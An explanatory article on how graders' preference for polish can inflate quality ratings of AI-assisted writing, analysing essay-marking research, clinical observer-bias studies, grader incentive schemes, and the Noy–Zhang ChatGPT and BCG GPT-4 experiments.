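# Grader Bias Toward Polished AI-Assisted Work in Quality Ratings

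## What a quality rating measures, and how polish can move it

Many studies of AI assistance test whether it helps people do better work. For some jobs, researchers can count results, such as support calls resolved or parts assembled. They can't measure the quality of a report, essay or research proposal this way, so they usually have a grader read and score the finished text. The grader may be a professional in the field, a teacher or a language model (a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT). When texts written with AI help score higher, the researchers conclude that AI raised the quality of the work.

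The conclusion holds only if the scores measure *substance*, the qualities the researchers want to score, such as correct conclusions, sound reasoning, useful content and a plan that would work. *Polish* covers the surface features that can change while the substance stays the same, such as fluency, correct grammar, length, headings, lists and layout. Language models can easily add polish to text on any subject. A grader who rewards polish will record a gain from AI even where the substance is unchanged, while a grader who recognises AI text and dislikes it may record a loss.

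Suppose two analysts each write a one-page memo on whether their company should close a warehouse. Both recommend closing it because the lease runs out in March and another site has room for the stock. The first memo is a single block of text with two spelling mistakes and a sentence that breaks off halfway. The second has a heading, a one-line summary at the top, short paragraphs and no errors. A manager who acted on either memo would get the same result. If a grader gives the first memo 5 out of 10 and the second 7, polish accounts for the two points. If the second analyst had used a chatbot to tidy a draft, those two points would count as a quality gain from AI in an experiment that scored memos this way.

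### From scores to a treatment effect

Researchers often use a randomised experiment to measure the effect of AI access. They recruit people, randomly choose who may use the AI tool, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment means the two groups start out alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome that the tool causes, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

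Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't correct bias in the scoring. If graders reward polish and the tool adds it, polish will raise the AI group's ratings in every repetition of the experiment. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

Studies score work on different scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, about two thirds of scores lie within one SD of the average. If memo scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 1.5 points, a gain of 0.75 points is 0.5 SD, which would move a memo from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. By convention, researchers call 0.2 SD a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

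Graders usually work from a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. They give one overall score with a holistic rubric, or separate scores for qualities such as reasoning, sources and style with an analytic one. Testing specialists use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the quality the score is meant to measure, as when a history student loses marks for bad handwriting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists "superficial fluency or verbosity" from AI as a source of this variance.

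An analytic rubric scores style separately, but polish may still raise the other scores because of the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined this term for the way one good trait raises people's judgement of the others. A grader who enjoys reading a memo may score its reasoning higher too, without noticing.

*Nominal blinding* means that the researchers do not tell graders which texts had AI help. *Effective blinding* also requires that graders cannot tell from the texts themselves. An experiment can easily have nominal blinding without effective blinding.

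### A simple model of the measured gain

A short formula keeps the parts apart:

> measured gain = change in substance + (weight on polish × change in polish) − (penalty for suspected AI × change in suspicion)

Each change is the average for the AI group minus the average for the group without AI. The weight on polish is how many points graders add for one extra standard deviation of polish when the substance stays fixed. Suspicion is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a grader assigns to a text having come from AI. The penalty is how many points the grader would deduct if certain that it had.

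In an invented example on a 10-point scale, AI access raises substance by 0.4 points and polish by 1.5 SD. Graders give 0.6 points per SD of polish, which adds 0.9 points. With no penalty for suspected AI use, the measured gain is 1.3 points, roughly 70% of it from polish. If suspicion rises from 0.1 in the group without AI to 0.6 in the group with it, and the penalty is 1 point, the measured gain falls by 0.5 points to 0.8. The penalty partly offsets the effect of polish, but the measured gain is still twice the true change in substance.

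Other penalties give other results from the same texts:

| Penalty for suspected AI | Change in substance | Added by polish | Removed by suspicion | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 point | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 points | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 points | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

With a penalty of 1.8 points the experiment gets the right answer by luck, and a different panel of graders would lose it again. With a penalty of 3 points the researchers would report that AI made the work worse, when in fact it made the work slightly better. (How large the penalty really is depends on the graders, and researchers study it by varying what they believe about a text's author.)

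The model is crude in two ways. It treats the weight on polish as constant, although a grader probably cares more about the step from messy to clean than about the step from clean to immaculate. It also adds polish and substance as if neither affected the other, but a clear layout can help a grader notice a good argument or a flaw in one. Still, it shows that an ordinary experiment yields only the measured gain, a problem that finer models share. The scores alone cannot show whether a gain of 0.8 came with a large improvement in substance, no change, or a decline.

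### When polish is part of the quality

Graders are sometimes right to reward polish. A press release is written so that journalists will read it and reuse its sentences, and a clumsy one fails at that purpose. If AI makes press releases more fluent, it makes them better, and the polish term should count as part of the gain.

A diagnosis is at the other end. A beautifully organised note doesn't help a patient with appendicitis if it concludes that they have indigestion. Similarly, the test of a laboratory protocol or an evacuation plan is whether it works when somebody carries it out.

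Most professional writing falls in between. The manager with the warehouse memo may have thirty others to get through, and a summary at the top saves time and prevents misreading. One way to handle such cases is to count part of the effect of polish as quality and the rest as error. Suppose the company decides that clear presentation is worth 0.2 points per SD, but its graders award 0.6. Of the 0.9 points that polish added in the example, 0.3 are then a real improvement and 0.6 are error, so the true gain is 0.7 points. The researchers have to choose the 0.2 figure before they look at the scores, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

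A second defence of graders who rely on polish is that it used to be informative. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, point out that in ordinary classes the students who know the subject also tend to write well. A hurried grader who took clean prose as a sign of knowledge would often have been right. AI help weakens that link, since a person who knows little about a subject can now hand in clean prose on it. Graders may keep relying on polish even though it has become a less accurate sign of knowledge.

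### Essay marking before AI

Education researchers were measuring how much polish affects grades long before language models existed. In their cleanest experiments, graders score two versions of an essay that differ only in presentation. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, pooled the experiments they could find, from 17 papers going back to 1929. On average, poor handwriting lowered the score of the same essay by 0.76 SD, grammar errors by 0.56 SD, and spelling errors by 0.38 SD.

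In most of these experiments, the graders' task was to judge content. In one of them, published in 1966, Scannell and Marshall had 66 trainee teachers score versions of an essay. Ten grammar errors lowered its score by about half a standard deviation even though, as Rezaei and Lovorn note, the graders had been told to consider only content.

These numbers do not transfer directly to AI-assisted work. The estimates for spelling and grammar rest on five experiments each, mostly with untrained graders. The experiments also compared clean pages with clearly flawed ones, and in one experiment 13% of the words were misspelled. Graham and colleagues caution that nobody had tested how many errors it takes to bias graders, for instance whether misspelling 1% or 2% of the words would be enough. Professionals who use a chatbot often start with a decent draft and end with an immaculate one, and that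 change could raise ratings much less.

Neatness can even lower scores. In seven comparisons where researchers typed up handwritten essays, keeping every error, the typed copies scored 0.48 SD below the originals. Graham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which graders said they preferred handwriting, even though it was harder to read. They gave writers of handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt and expected typed essays to be finished and edited. So a surface feature can raise the standard that graders apply to the words, and it is at least plausible that obvious AI polish does the same.

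Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether a rubric limits the effect of polish to the points assigned to it. They wrote two essays answering a question about economic globalisation. One was eloquent but did not properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and used suitable sources, but the researchers deliberately added 20 language errors. More than 300 students, many of them working teachers, each graded one essay, first without a rubric and then with one. Writing mechanics counted for only 10 of the rubric's 100 points.

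With the rubric, the eloquent essay averaged 68.2 points and the correct one 58.8. The halo effect shows in the separate criteria. The eloquent essay got 18.2 points out of 25 for understanding the implications of globalisation, which it had largely failed to discuss, while the correct essay got 16.1. The eloquent essay also got 8.7 out of 15 for citations, although it cited no sources.

The headline gap may be overstated, however. The eloquent essay's average of 68.2 comes from 287 scores, but the paper describes only 156 graders for that essay. Averaging the groups it does describe gives about 63, which cuts the gap from nine points to four. All of the remaining gap comes from the education students, who gave the eloquent essay 68.0 and the correct one 58.5. Business students scored the two almost equally, at 58.4 and 59.2.

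Even a tie is a poor result for a rubric that gave 90 points to things other than mechanics. Oddly, the business students scored the correct essay five points higher when they graded *without* the rubric, and that lead nearly disappeared when they used it. None of the graders had been trained on the rubric, which may explain part of the failure. Because the two essays differed in content as well as polish, the experiment shows a halo effect but doesn't give a clean estimate of its weight for the model.

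Length is harder to classify than spelling. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 timed English essays by German and Swiss secondary students, which trained raters had scored for quality. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count to the statistical model raised this to 62%. Some of the extra 24 percentage points may reflect writing skills that the proficiency measures missed, so the full increase cannot count as bias.

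In a follow-up experiment, the researchers picked 45 of the essays so that length had no relation to the trained raters' scores, and had 84 trainee teachers grade a selection on the same 0-to-5 scale. This time long essays scored lower, averaging 2.70 against 3.11 for short ones. The difference was largest among the weak essays, where long ones averaged 1.49 and short ones 2.33.

The trainees may have been biased against length, perhaps because longer texts in a foreign language contain more mistakes. Or the trained raters may have given length too much credit all along. In that case, a short essay with the same official score as a long one was the better essay, and the trainees were right to prefer it. Fleckenstein and colleagues lean towards trusting the trained raters, arguing that length in a 30-minute essay shows fluency and leaves room to develop an argument, while in an e-mail it would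 be a fault. But the data can't show which explanation is right, because the study compared the graders only with other graders.

### When assessors know who got the treatment

Medical researchers have studied a problem similar to the suspicion problem. In many clinical trials, a doctor or nurse rates how a patient is doing, and an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see more improvement in them. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) found 24 trials that had used the same rating scale with both an assessor who knew the patient's group and one who did not. Sixteen of these trials had data they could pool, covering 2,854 patients with conditions from facial wrinkles to Parkinson's disease.

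The blinded assessors found an average treatment effect of 0.34 SD. The unblinded ones found an effect 0.23 SD larger, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.06 to 0.40. They exaggerated the effect by 68%, though the interval around that figure is very wide, from 14% to 230%. In individual trials, they ranged from overstating the effect by 1.10 SD to understating it by 0.14 SD. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves.

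Agreement between assessors did not protect against bias. The trial with the largest exaggeration, which tested a wrinkle filler, used a scale on which raters normally agree very well (an agreement coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). People who share a bias will agree with one another, so consistent grading in an AI study does not prove that the grading is accurate.

Part of the 0.23 SD exaggeration may be unrelated to what the assessors knew. In ten of the trials, the two assessors also used different procedures. For example, one worked from photographs while the other saw the patient in person. In the six trials where both used the same procedure, the exaggeration was only 0.09 SD, and its interval included zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not think these differences drove their result, but with so few trials it is hard to be sure.

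*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, a 2012 companion review by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients. It covers outcomes with only two values, such as whether a wound healed. The usual measure for such outcomes is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the treated and untreated groups. Unblinded assessors produced odds ratios that exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average (interval 4% to 57%). They recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, 18% fewer among untreated patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. In the typical trial, reclassifying only about 3% of patients would have removed the distortion.

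A larger study with a different design found no evidence of exaggeration. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with separate trials of similar treatments that had not, across 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. For outcomes that depend on an assessor's judgement, the ratio between the two sets of results was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means that the trials without blinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect. Hróbjartsson was also a senior member of this team, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups.

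Trials with and without blinding may differ in many other ways that affect their results, which weakens comparisons between them. Moustgaard and colleagues give this and imprecision as possible reasons for their result, and still recommend blinding. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors overstate benefits, and the comparisons between trials as low-certainty evidence. That ordering seems right. The within-trial results are good grounds for believing that knowing the treatment can move a rating by a meaningful amount, though the between-trial results are a reason not to assume that it moves every rating by 68%.

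The direction of the bias may also differ for AI. Assessors in a medical trial often hope that the new treatment works, whereas a grader who learns that a text came from a chatbot may be impressed or annoyed. Blinding is also harder with texts. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which supposedly blinded assessors could tell which patients had been treated, for instance because an X-ray showed the ceramic material that only those patients had received. A grader of AI-assisted writing is often in a similar position, because the wording and layout that might reveal the use of AI are part of the text being graded.

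Even in trials with human assessors and long-established rules, reports of blinding can lack detail. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind to the treatment, but five did not explain how the researchers kept them blind.

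## The 2023 ChatGPT experiment on professional writing

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang began one of the first large experiments on AI-assisted writing. *Science* published the results that July as *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Noy and Zhang used Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, to recruit 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks that resembled work in their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report, an analysis plan or a delicate email.

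Between the two tasks, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and learned they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. About 80% of the treatment group then used ChatGPT. Because everyone had done the first task before signing up, Noy and Zhang could compare how much each person's grade changed.

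On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The treatment group took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher, or 0.45 SD. The accepted manuscript gives 0.45 SD in its text, but its graph shows 0.41 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.59. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper has 0.45 in both places, so the later text may have kept the old number. Between 10% and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT anyway, so using it probably raised grades by more than the difference between the groups.

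### How the graders worked

Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each text on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave an overall grade and separate grades for writing quality, content quality and originality. Noy and Zhang asked them to treat each text as if they had come across it at work. Graders earned $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus a bonus of up to $8 based on how closely their grades correlated with those of other graders who saw the same texts. Most of the writers also earned at least a dollar for every point they received.

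The graders were nominally blinded. They did not know which texts involved ChatGPT, but the article does not report whether they could guess. Suspicion was probably low in early 2023. Among the participants, who were professionals in the same fields as the graders, 30% had never heard of ChatGPT and 68% had never used it. If the graders were similar, few would have been looking for AI text, let alone marking it down. In that case, the penalty term in the formula for the measured gain was close to zero, and little would have offset any reward for polish.

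### What a correlation of 0.44 can show

When two graders scored the same text, their grades correlated at 0.44 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That correlation is modest, but the average of three grades is more dependable than any one of them. Each grade can be treated as the sum of a shared part, which any grader from this pool would tend to give the text, and a personal part. With a correlation of 0.44, the shared part makes up 44% of the variance in single grades (variance is the square of the standard deviation) and the personal part 56%. Averaging three grades leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the personal variance by three, to about 19% of the single-grade variance. The shared part then makes up 44/(44 + 19), or about 70%, of the variance in the average.

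The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of graders *k* and any correlation *r* between them:

> reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 1.32/1.88, or about 0.70. This means that if Noy and Zhang had hired a second panel of three for every text, the two panels' average grades should have correlated at about that level.

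This is respectable for grades on writing, but it doesn't show why the graders agree. They may all recognize good analysis, like tidy paragraphs, or both. Suppose half of the shared variance comes from substance and half from polish, and the two are unrelated across texts. The table compares this case with one where graders respond only to substance.

| Graders per text | Reliability of the average | Correlation with substance if graders share only substance | Correlation with substance if half of what they share is polish |
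|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Both cases produce the same agreement, so nobody could distinguish them from the grades alone. Extra graders help much less in the last column, where the correlation cannot exceed 0.71. A shared taste for polish biases an experiment's estimate, while graders' personal quirks only make it less precise.

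Work psychologists had a version of this argument over supervisors' ratings of employees. In *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, Murphy and DeShon (2000) object to calling correlations between raters reliability. They argue that raters differ systematically, so the differences between their ratings are not the random error that the Spearman–Brown calculation assumes. According to *Progress in psychometrics*, their reply to critics, the critics insisted that reliability should not be confused with validity (whether a score measures what it is meant to). On either view, 0.70 is not evidence that the grades measured substance.

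Using experienced graders may not solve the problem either. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two earlier studies comparing experienced essay graders with novices. The researchers expected experience to weaken the link between an essay's length and its score, but the link was slightly stronger among the experienced graders.

### What pay for agreement rewards

Noy and Zhang had no answer key, so they couldn't pay graders for being right. A flat fee would have given graders no financial reason to read carefully. Paying them for agreeing with each other makes sense if careful readers tend to give similar grades, but graders can also agree without reading carefully.

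Suppose two graders sort essays into good and bad, and each earns $1 whenever their ratings match. Reading an essay carefully takes effort that each grader values at 20 cents. If both read carefully, they agree 80% of the time, so each nets 60 cents per essay on average. If both judge by formatting alone, which takes no effort and looks the same to everyone, they always agree and each nets $1. But a grader who expects the other to read carefully should do the same, because judging by formatting would then produce a match only half the time, for an average of 50 cents. Either habit can therefore sustain itself, though graders net more when both judge by formatting.

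Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general version of this for cases such as students grading each other's essays. In their model, each grader can observe one signal about quality, which takes effort, and another unrelated to quality, which takes none. Their examples of the second signal are length, formatting and grammatical errors, which a student can notice at a glance. If the payer sees only the reports and doesn't know the signals' statistics in advance, no payment rule can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the most profitable pattern for everyone.

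Noy and Zhang based graders' bonuses on how well their grades correlated with other graders' grades, not on exact matches. A grader who gave every text a 5 would not earn the bonus this way, because grades that never vary can't correlate with anyone else's. Grading by polish would still work, because polish varies from text to text and every grader can see it.

The bonus also discourages unusual insight. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people whose answers nobody can check, and describes simple agreement schemes as guessing games about the majority opinion. In its example, someone who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx does better to label it "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a grader who spots a subtle flaw in an analysis plan can expect to lose money by marking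 the plan down if the other two graders are likely to miss it.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people on a fixed wage were more honest. But the game ran for many rounds, and an honest report took no effort. By contrast, in a forecasting trial with 1,284 people, participants whose pay depended on matching the predictions of a group of skilled forecasters were more accurate than participants without such an incentive. They may have assumed that the skilled forecasters were close to the truth, so the best way to match them was to predict accurately.

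Noy and Zhang's graders had at most 14 texts per session to learn any such coordination from, and the bonus was never more than a third of their pay. I would be surprised if they set out to grade by formatting.

More likely, the bonus made the graders read more carefully but also nudged them towards the obvious verdict. It also means the 0.44 comes from graders who were trying to agree.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) used the same incentive in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. They recruited 309 graders with a master's degree or PhD and excluded 23 who failed a comprehension check. Three or four graders, who did not know which students had AI access, scored each essay from 0 to 10 overall and on five qualities. Each grader read two sample essays with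 suggested scores, then graded five essays for $15 and a chance at a $10 bonus, which was more likely if their scores resembled those of other graders. For the main results, Contractor and Reyes averaged the human scores with a language model's.

Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler payment rule for cases where some trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, are available. The payer checks a random share of each grader's grades against a trusted grader's, pays for agreement on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. If the checks are frequent enough, careful grading is the best policy whatever the other graders do. The trusted graders must themselves be unbiased, because if they favor polish, the other graders will learn to reward it too.

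### Was the gain mostly polish?

Polish could explain a gain of this size. In the essay experiments from before AI, grammar errors alone lowered an essay's score by more than ChatGPT raised scores here, although the working professionals in this experiment probably made fewer errors than those essays contained.

The grades for writing, content and originality all rose by similar amounts. If ChatGPT had improved only the prose, the writing grade should have risen more than the content grade. The similar increases fit a real improvement in all three, but they also fit a halo effect. In Noy and Zhang's working paper, about half of the treated participants had an average writing grade on the first task equal to their average overall grade, which suggests that the graders barely separated the categories. The rise in originality is also odd for texts that came largely from one chatbot.

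Contractor and Reyes found more variation between categories. With AI available, the essays gained most on organisation (0.31 SD), followed by style and accuracy (0.29 SD each), and least on use of evidence (0.16 SD) and relevance to the question (0.12 SD). A week later, the same students wrote another essay without AI. Those who had access to AI for the first essay led most on evidence (0.35 SD) and least on organisation (0.15 SD). AI seems to have supplied some of the structure in the first essay while the students retained some of the knowledge, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that.

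In Noy and Zhang's working paper, people who wrote poorly relative to their other skills did not gain the most from ChatGPT, whether Noy and Zhang measured relative writing skill by the participants' own ranking or by the grades on the first task. This counts against the polish explanation, because these people should have gained the most if ChatGPT mainly repaired bad prose. The test is weak, however, because the graders hardly distinguished writing from overall quality and most users handed in ChatGPT's prose instead of repairing their own.

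Noy and Zhang also had graders score raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output did. A third of the treatment group reported submitting the first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. Those who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and many of their changes were as small as filling in a placeholder. Participants who edited longer did not get higher grades, and the working paper found no advantage over raw output even among participants who could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7.

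The experiment largely compared GPT-3.5's writing with that of professionals who had about 27 minutes. The gain may still have been real, since GPT-3.5 may have thought of points that a hurried manager left out. But it is hard to interpret the finding that editing didn't raise the grades. The edits may have added nothing, or a few people may have corrected mistakes that the graders couldn't notice.

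The graders would have missed factual mistakes because the tasks did not require precise factual accuracy, and nobody checked for it. Noy and Zhang explain that looking up one or two facts would have felt artificial, while checking open-ended research would have exceeded their budget for graders. A press release with an invented statistic could therefore score as well as one with a real statistic. This is the largest gap in the evidence on substance. The later consulting experiment with GPT-4 did include a task with a correct answer.

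The article also does not compare word counts between the groups, although a chatbot can produce a longer text with little extra effort from the user. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between the length of a written answer and its rated quality. If ChatGPT users submitted much longer texts, length could explain a good part of their gain. However, in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, which asked for about 500 words, AI access raised ratings by 0.34 SD with no significant change in length.

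Noy and Zhang also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. Among them, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 SD, but the result was not statistically significant, and the two groups had already differed on the first task. The working paper gives 0.39 SD for the same comparison, with a *p*-value of 0.13 (a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if ChatGPT had no effect). Fixing the time tests whether ChatGPT helps people who work equally long, but it cannot separate polish from substance. It may even widen the gap in polish, because people writing unaided had little time left to tidy their drafts.

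### What the 18% means

Polish was a large part of many of these tasks. Noy and Zhang describe them as calling for clear, persuasive and relatively generic writing, which they consider ChatGPT's main strength. A delicate email about a reorganisation succeeds if the staff understand it and don't take offence, and an experienced manager is a good judge of that. If ChatGPT made such emails smoother, the higher grades were deserved. But the 18% figure also covers tasks such as writing an analysis plan to help a company decide which customers should get push notifications, and a well-written plan can still pick the wrong customers.

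The percentage depends on the scale. On the second task, the average grade was 3.80 in the control group and 4.53 in the ChatGPT group, a gap of 0.73 points, or 19%. If the graders had made the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 6, the averages would have been 2.80 and 3.53, and the same gap would have been 26%. The 18% therefore means only that professionals who read short, self-contained texts without checking the facts gave moderately higher grades to those from the ChatGPT group, not that these texts were worth 18% more to an employer or contained 18% more good ideas.

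The experiment also doesn't show that the writers became more skilled. Contractor and Reyes's data include an example of higher scores without lasting improvement, though from only seven students, who had AI do the work for them. Their essays scored 1.50 SD above the control group's while they had AI, but 0.14 SD below the control group's a week later without AI.

The 40% fall in working time is more reliable than the quality ratings because it does not depend on the graders' taste. But it is a full saving only if nobody has to correct the text afterwards. Noy said in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that the speed gains might be smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write their own prompts.

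## The Boston Consulting Group experiment with GPT-4

Noy and Zhang could not check whether the texts with higher grades also gave better advice, but a larger experiment a few months later included a task with a right answer. In May and June 2023, 758 consultants at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked on exercises modelled on their jobs, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. The published account, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Organization Science* two and a half years after a working paper that reported larger gains in quality.

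All the consultants first did a practice task without AI. For the main task, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three groups: no AI, a chat tool running GPT-4, or the same tool plus brief training in writing prompts. About half (385) answered 18 questions about launching a new shoe, a task GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. The other 373 worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The "jagged frontier" in the paper's title is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. People have trouble seeing this boundary because tasks on either side can look equally difficult.

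The consultants had reasons to try hard. Honest effort earned them recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost this recognition, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

### A case with a right answer

The case concerned Kleding, an invented clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children. Consultants had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words. They had to recommend which brand to invest in to increase revenue and suggest ways to improve it. The accompanying spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the conclusion, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

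BCG consultants checked whether each note named the right brand. Separately, business school students and BCG consultants who had not taken part scored the notes from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive they were. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not tell these graders which brand was right.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
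| Average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

The three groups rank in opposite orders on the two measures. AI access was assigned at random, so differences between the consultants probably don't explain the reversal. The ranking of the two AI groups is less certain than the gap between either of them and the group without AI, because the differences between the AI groups were significant only at the 10% level on both measures.

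If coherence had been the only outcome, the experiment would have shown that AI improved strategic advice by 18% to 25%. The 2023 working paper of the same title called these scores "recommendation quality". A later survey, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), still lists an increase in recommendation quality alongside the drop in correctness. The 2026 article renames the measure "subjective coherence quality", which better describes what the graders scored.

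The graders were judging how well each note argued its case and did not have the correct answer, so it would be unfair to conclude that they were fooled. Part of the higher score may also reflect useful content, because the notes had to include suggestions for whichever brand they chose, and GPT-4 was good at producing those. The rubric for the practice case reserved its top marks for an "elaborate description" of how to carry out such suggestions, which also favours longer answers. But good suggestions are much less useful to a chief executive if they are for the wrong brand.

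The case also can't show how often ratings and correctness diverge, because the researchers chose a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. GPT-4 is now old, and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI has since passed documented human expert baselines on many well-specified tasks, though its abilities remain uneven. The case does show that graded quality can rise by a point or more on a 10-point scale while the advice gets worse, at least on the main question.

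### What wrong notes scored

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also looked at the consultants who chose the wrong brand. Without AI, their notes averaged 5.33 for coherence. Notes recommending the wrong brand scored 1.78 points higher with GPT-4 and 1.45 points higher with GPT-4 plus training, after adjusting for the writers' backgrounds and their coherence scores on the practice case. That puts wrong notes written with AI at around 7, about a point above the *correct* notes written without it, which averaged 5.95.

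The 1.4 to 1.8 points are a rough estimate of how much polish hides an error. Only about 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong, against 35 with GPT-4 and 50 with GPT-4 plus training, so the comparison depends on how graders scored those 20 or so notes. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 3.4 points for GPT-4 alone and from just above zero to 2.9 with training.

The comparison is also no longer randomized. The three arms started out alike, but AI access changed who answered wrongly. Consultants who failed without AI may have been careless or weak at this kind of case. The wrong answers in the AI groups came partly from similar consultants and partly from consultants who would have answered correctly without AI, and who may also write better notes.

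A rough calculation can estimate how much of the 1.45 points comes from the different mix of people. Suppose that nobody who would have been wrong without AI got the case right with it. In the group with training, 40% were wrong, compared with about 16% of the group without AI, so roughly six in ten of the wrong answers came from people who would have been right without GPT-4. If these people would have scored 5.95 without AI, like other consultants who got the case right, the mix explains about 0.4 points. They would have had to score about 7.7 without AI for it to explain all 1.45. That seems unlikely, because it would mean that mainly the best writers were wrong as a result of using GPT-4, and the adjustment for practice scores should already have removed some of the difference. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

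*AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes a cleaner test by the software company Atlassian, which kept the errors fixed and varied only the polish. Atlassian asked 903 office workers to review a draft proposal with two fundamental flaws. Some saw it with AI polish and others without. Reviewers of the polished version were significantly less likely to spot the flaws and less willing to criticise the draft. In a third version, labelling the polished text "Early Draft" almost entirely removed the effect. Since every reviewer saw the same two flaws, differences in who makes mistakes cannot explain the result. This is a company's study of one document, but it supports the less favourable reading of the BCG scores.

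### The 18 product tasks

The consultants in the other half of the experiment imagined they worked for a footwear company. They had 90 minutes to propose at least ten ideas for a shoe, pick one, divide the market into segments, write slogans, plan a focus group, and draft a 500-word memo and a press release, among other things. The last task was to outline a 2,500-word article about the whole process.

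Ten MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10, with three graders for each answer. Every question had a rubric for one of four qualities: creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness. The researchers told the graders to focus on the answers' quality, not their length. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38 points. GPT-4 added 1.31 points (29.9%), and GPT-4 plus training added 1.48 (33.9%).

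These gains are larger than the percentages suggest. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant from the group with training would have a higher average grade than one from the group without AI 98% of the time. The gain is about three times the standard deviation of average grades in the group without AI. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.45 SD gain in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because each BCG consultant's score averages up to 18 answers. Good and bad answers cancel out, so the averages lie close together and any gap looks large in standard deviations.

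Some of the gap could reflect better answers rather than polish, because consultants with GPT-4 had more time to finish. Those without AI took an average of 84 of their 90 minutes to reach the last question, leaving about six minutes to outline the article. Those with AI reached it after 61 to 65 minutes. The control group also answered only 82% of the questions, compared with 91% and 93% in the AI groups.

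Graders were supposed to reward polish on the writing questions, where the rubric required clear, well-organised prose with few errors. That makes sense, since one of these questions called for press release copy. The rubric for analytical thinking did not mention prose, but its upper levels required problems or factors to be identified "comprehensively", which is easier to do in a longer answer. AI raised grades substantially for all four qualities. As in Noy and Zhang's data, that could be a broad improvement or a halo effect.

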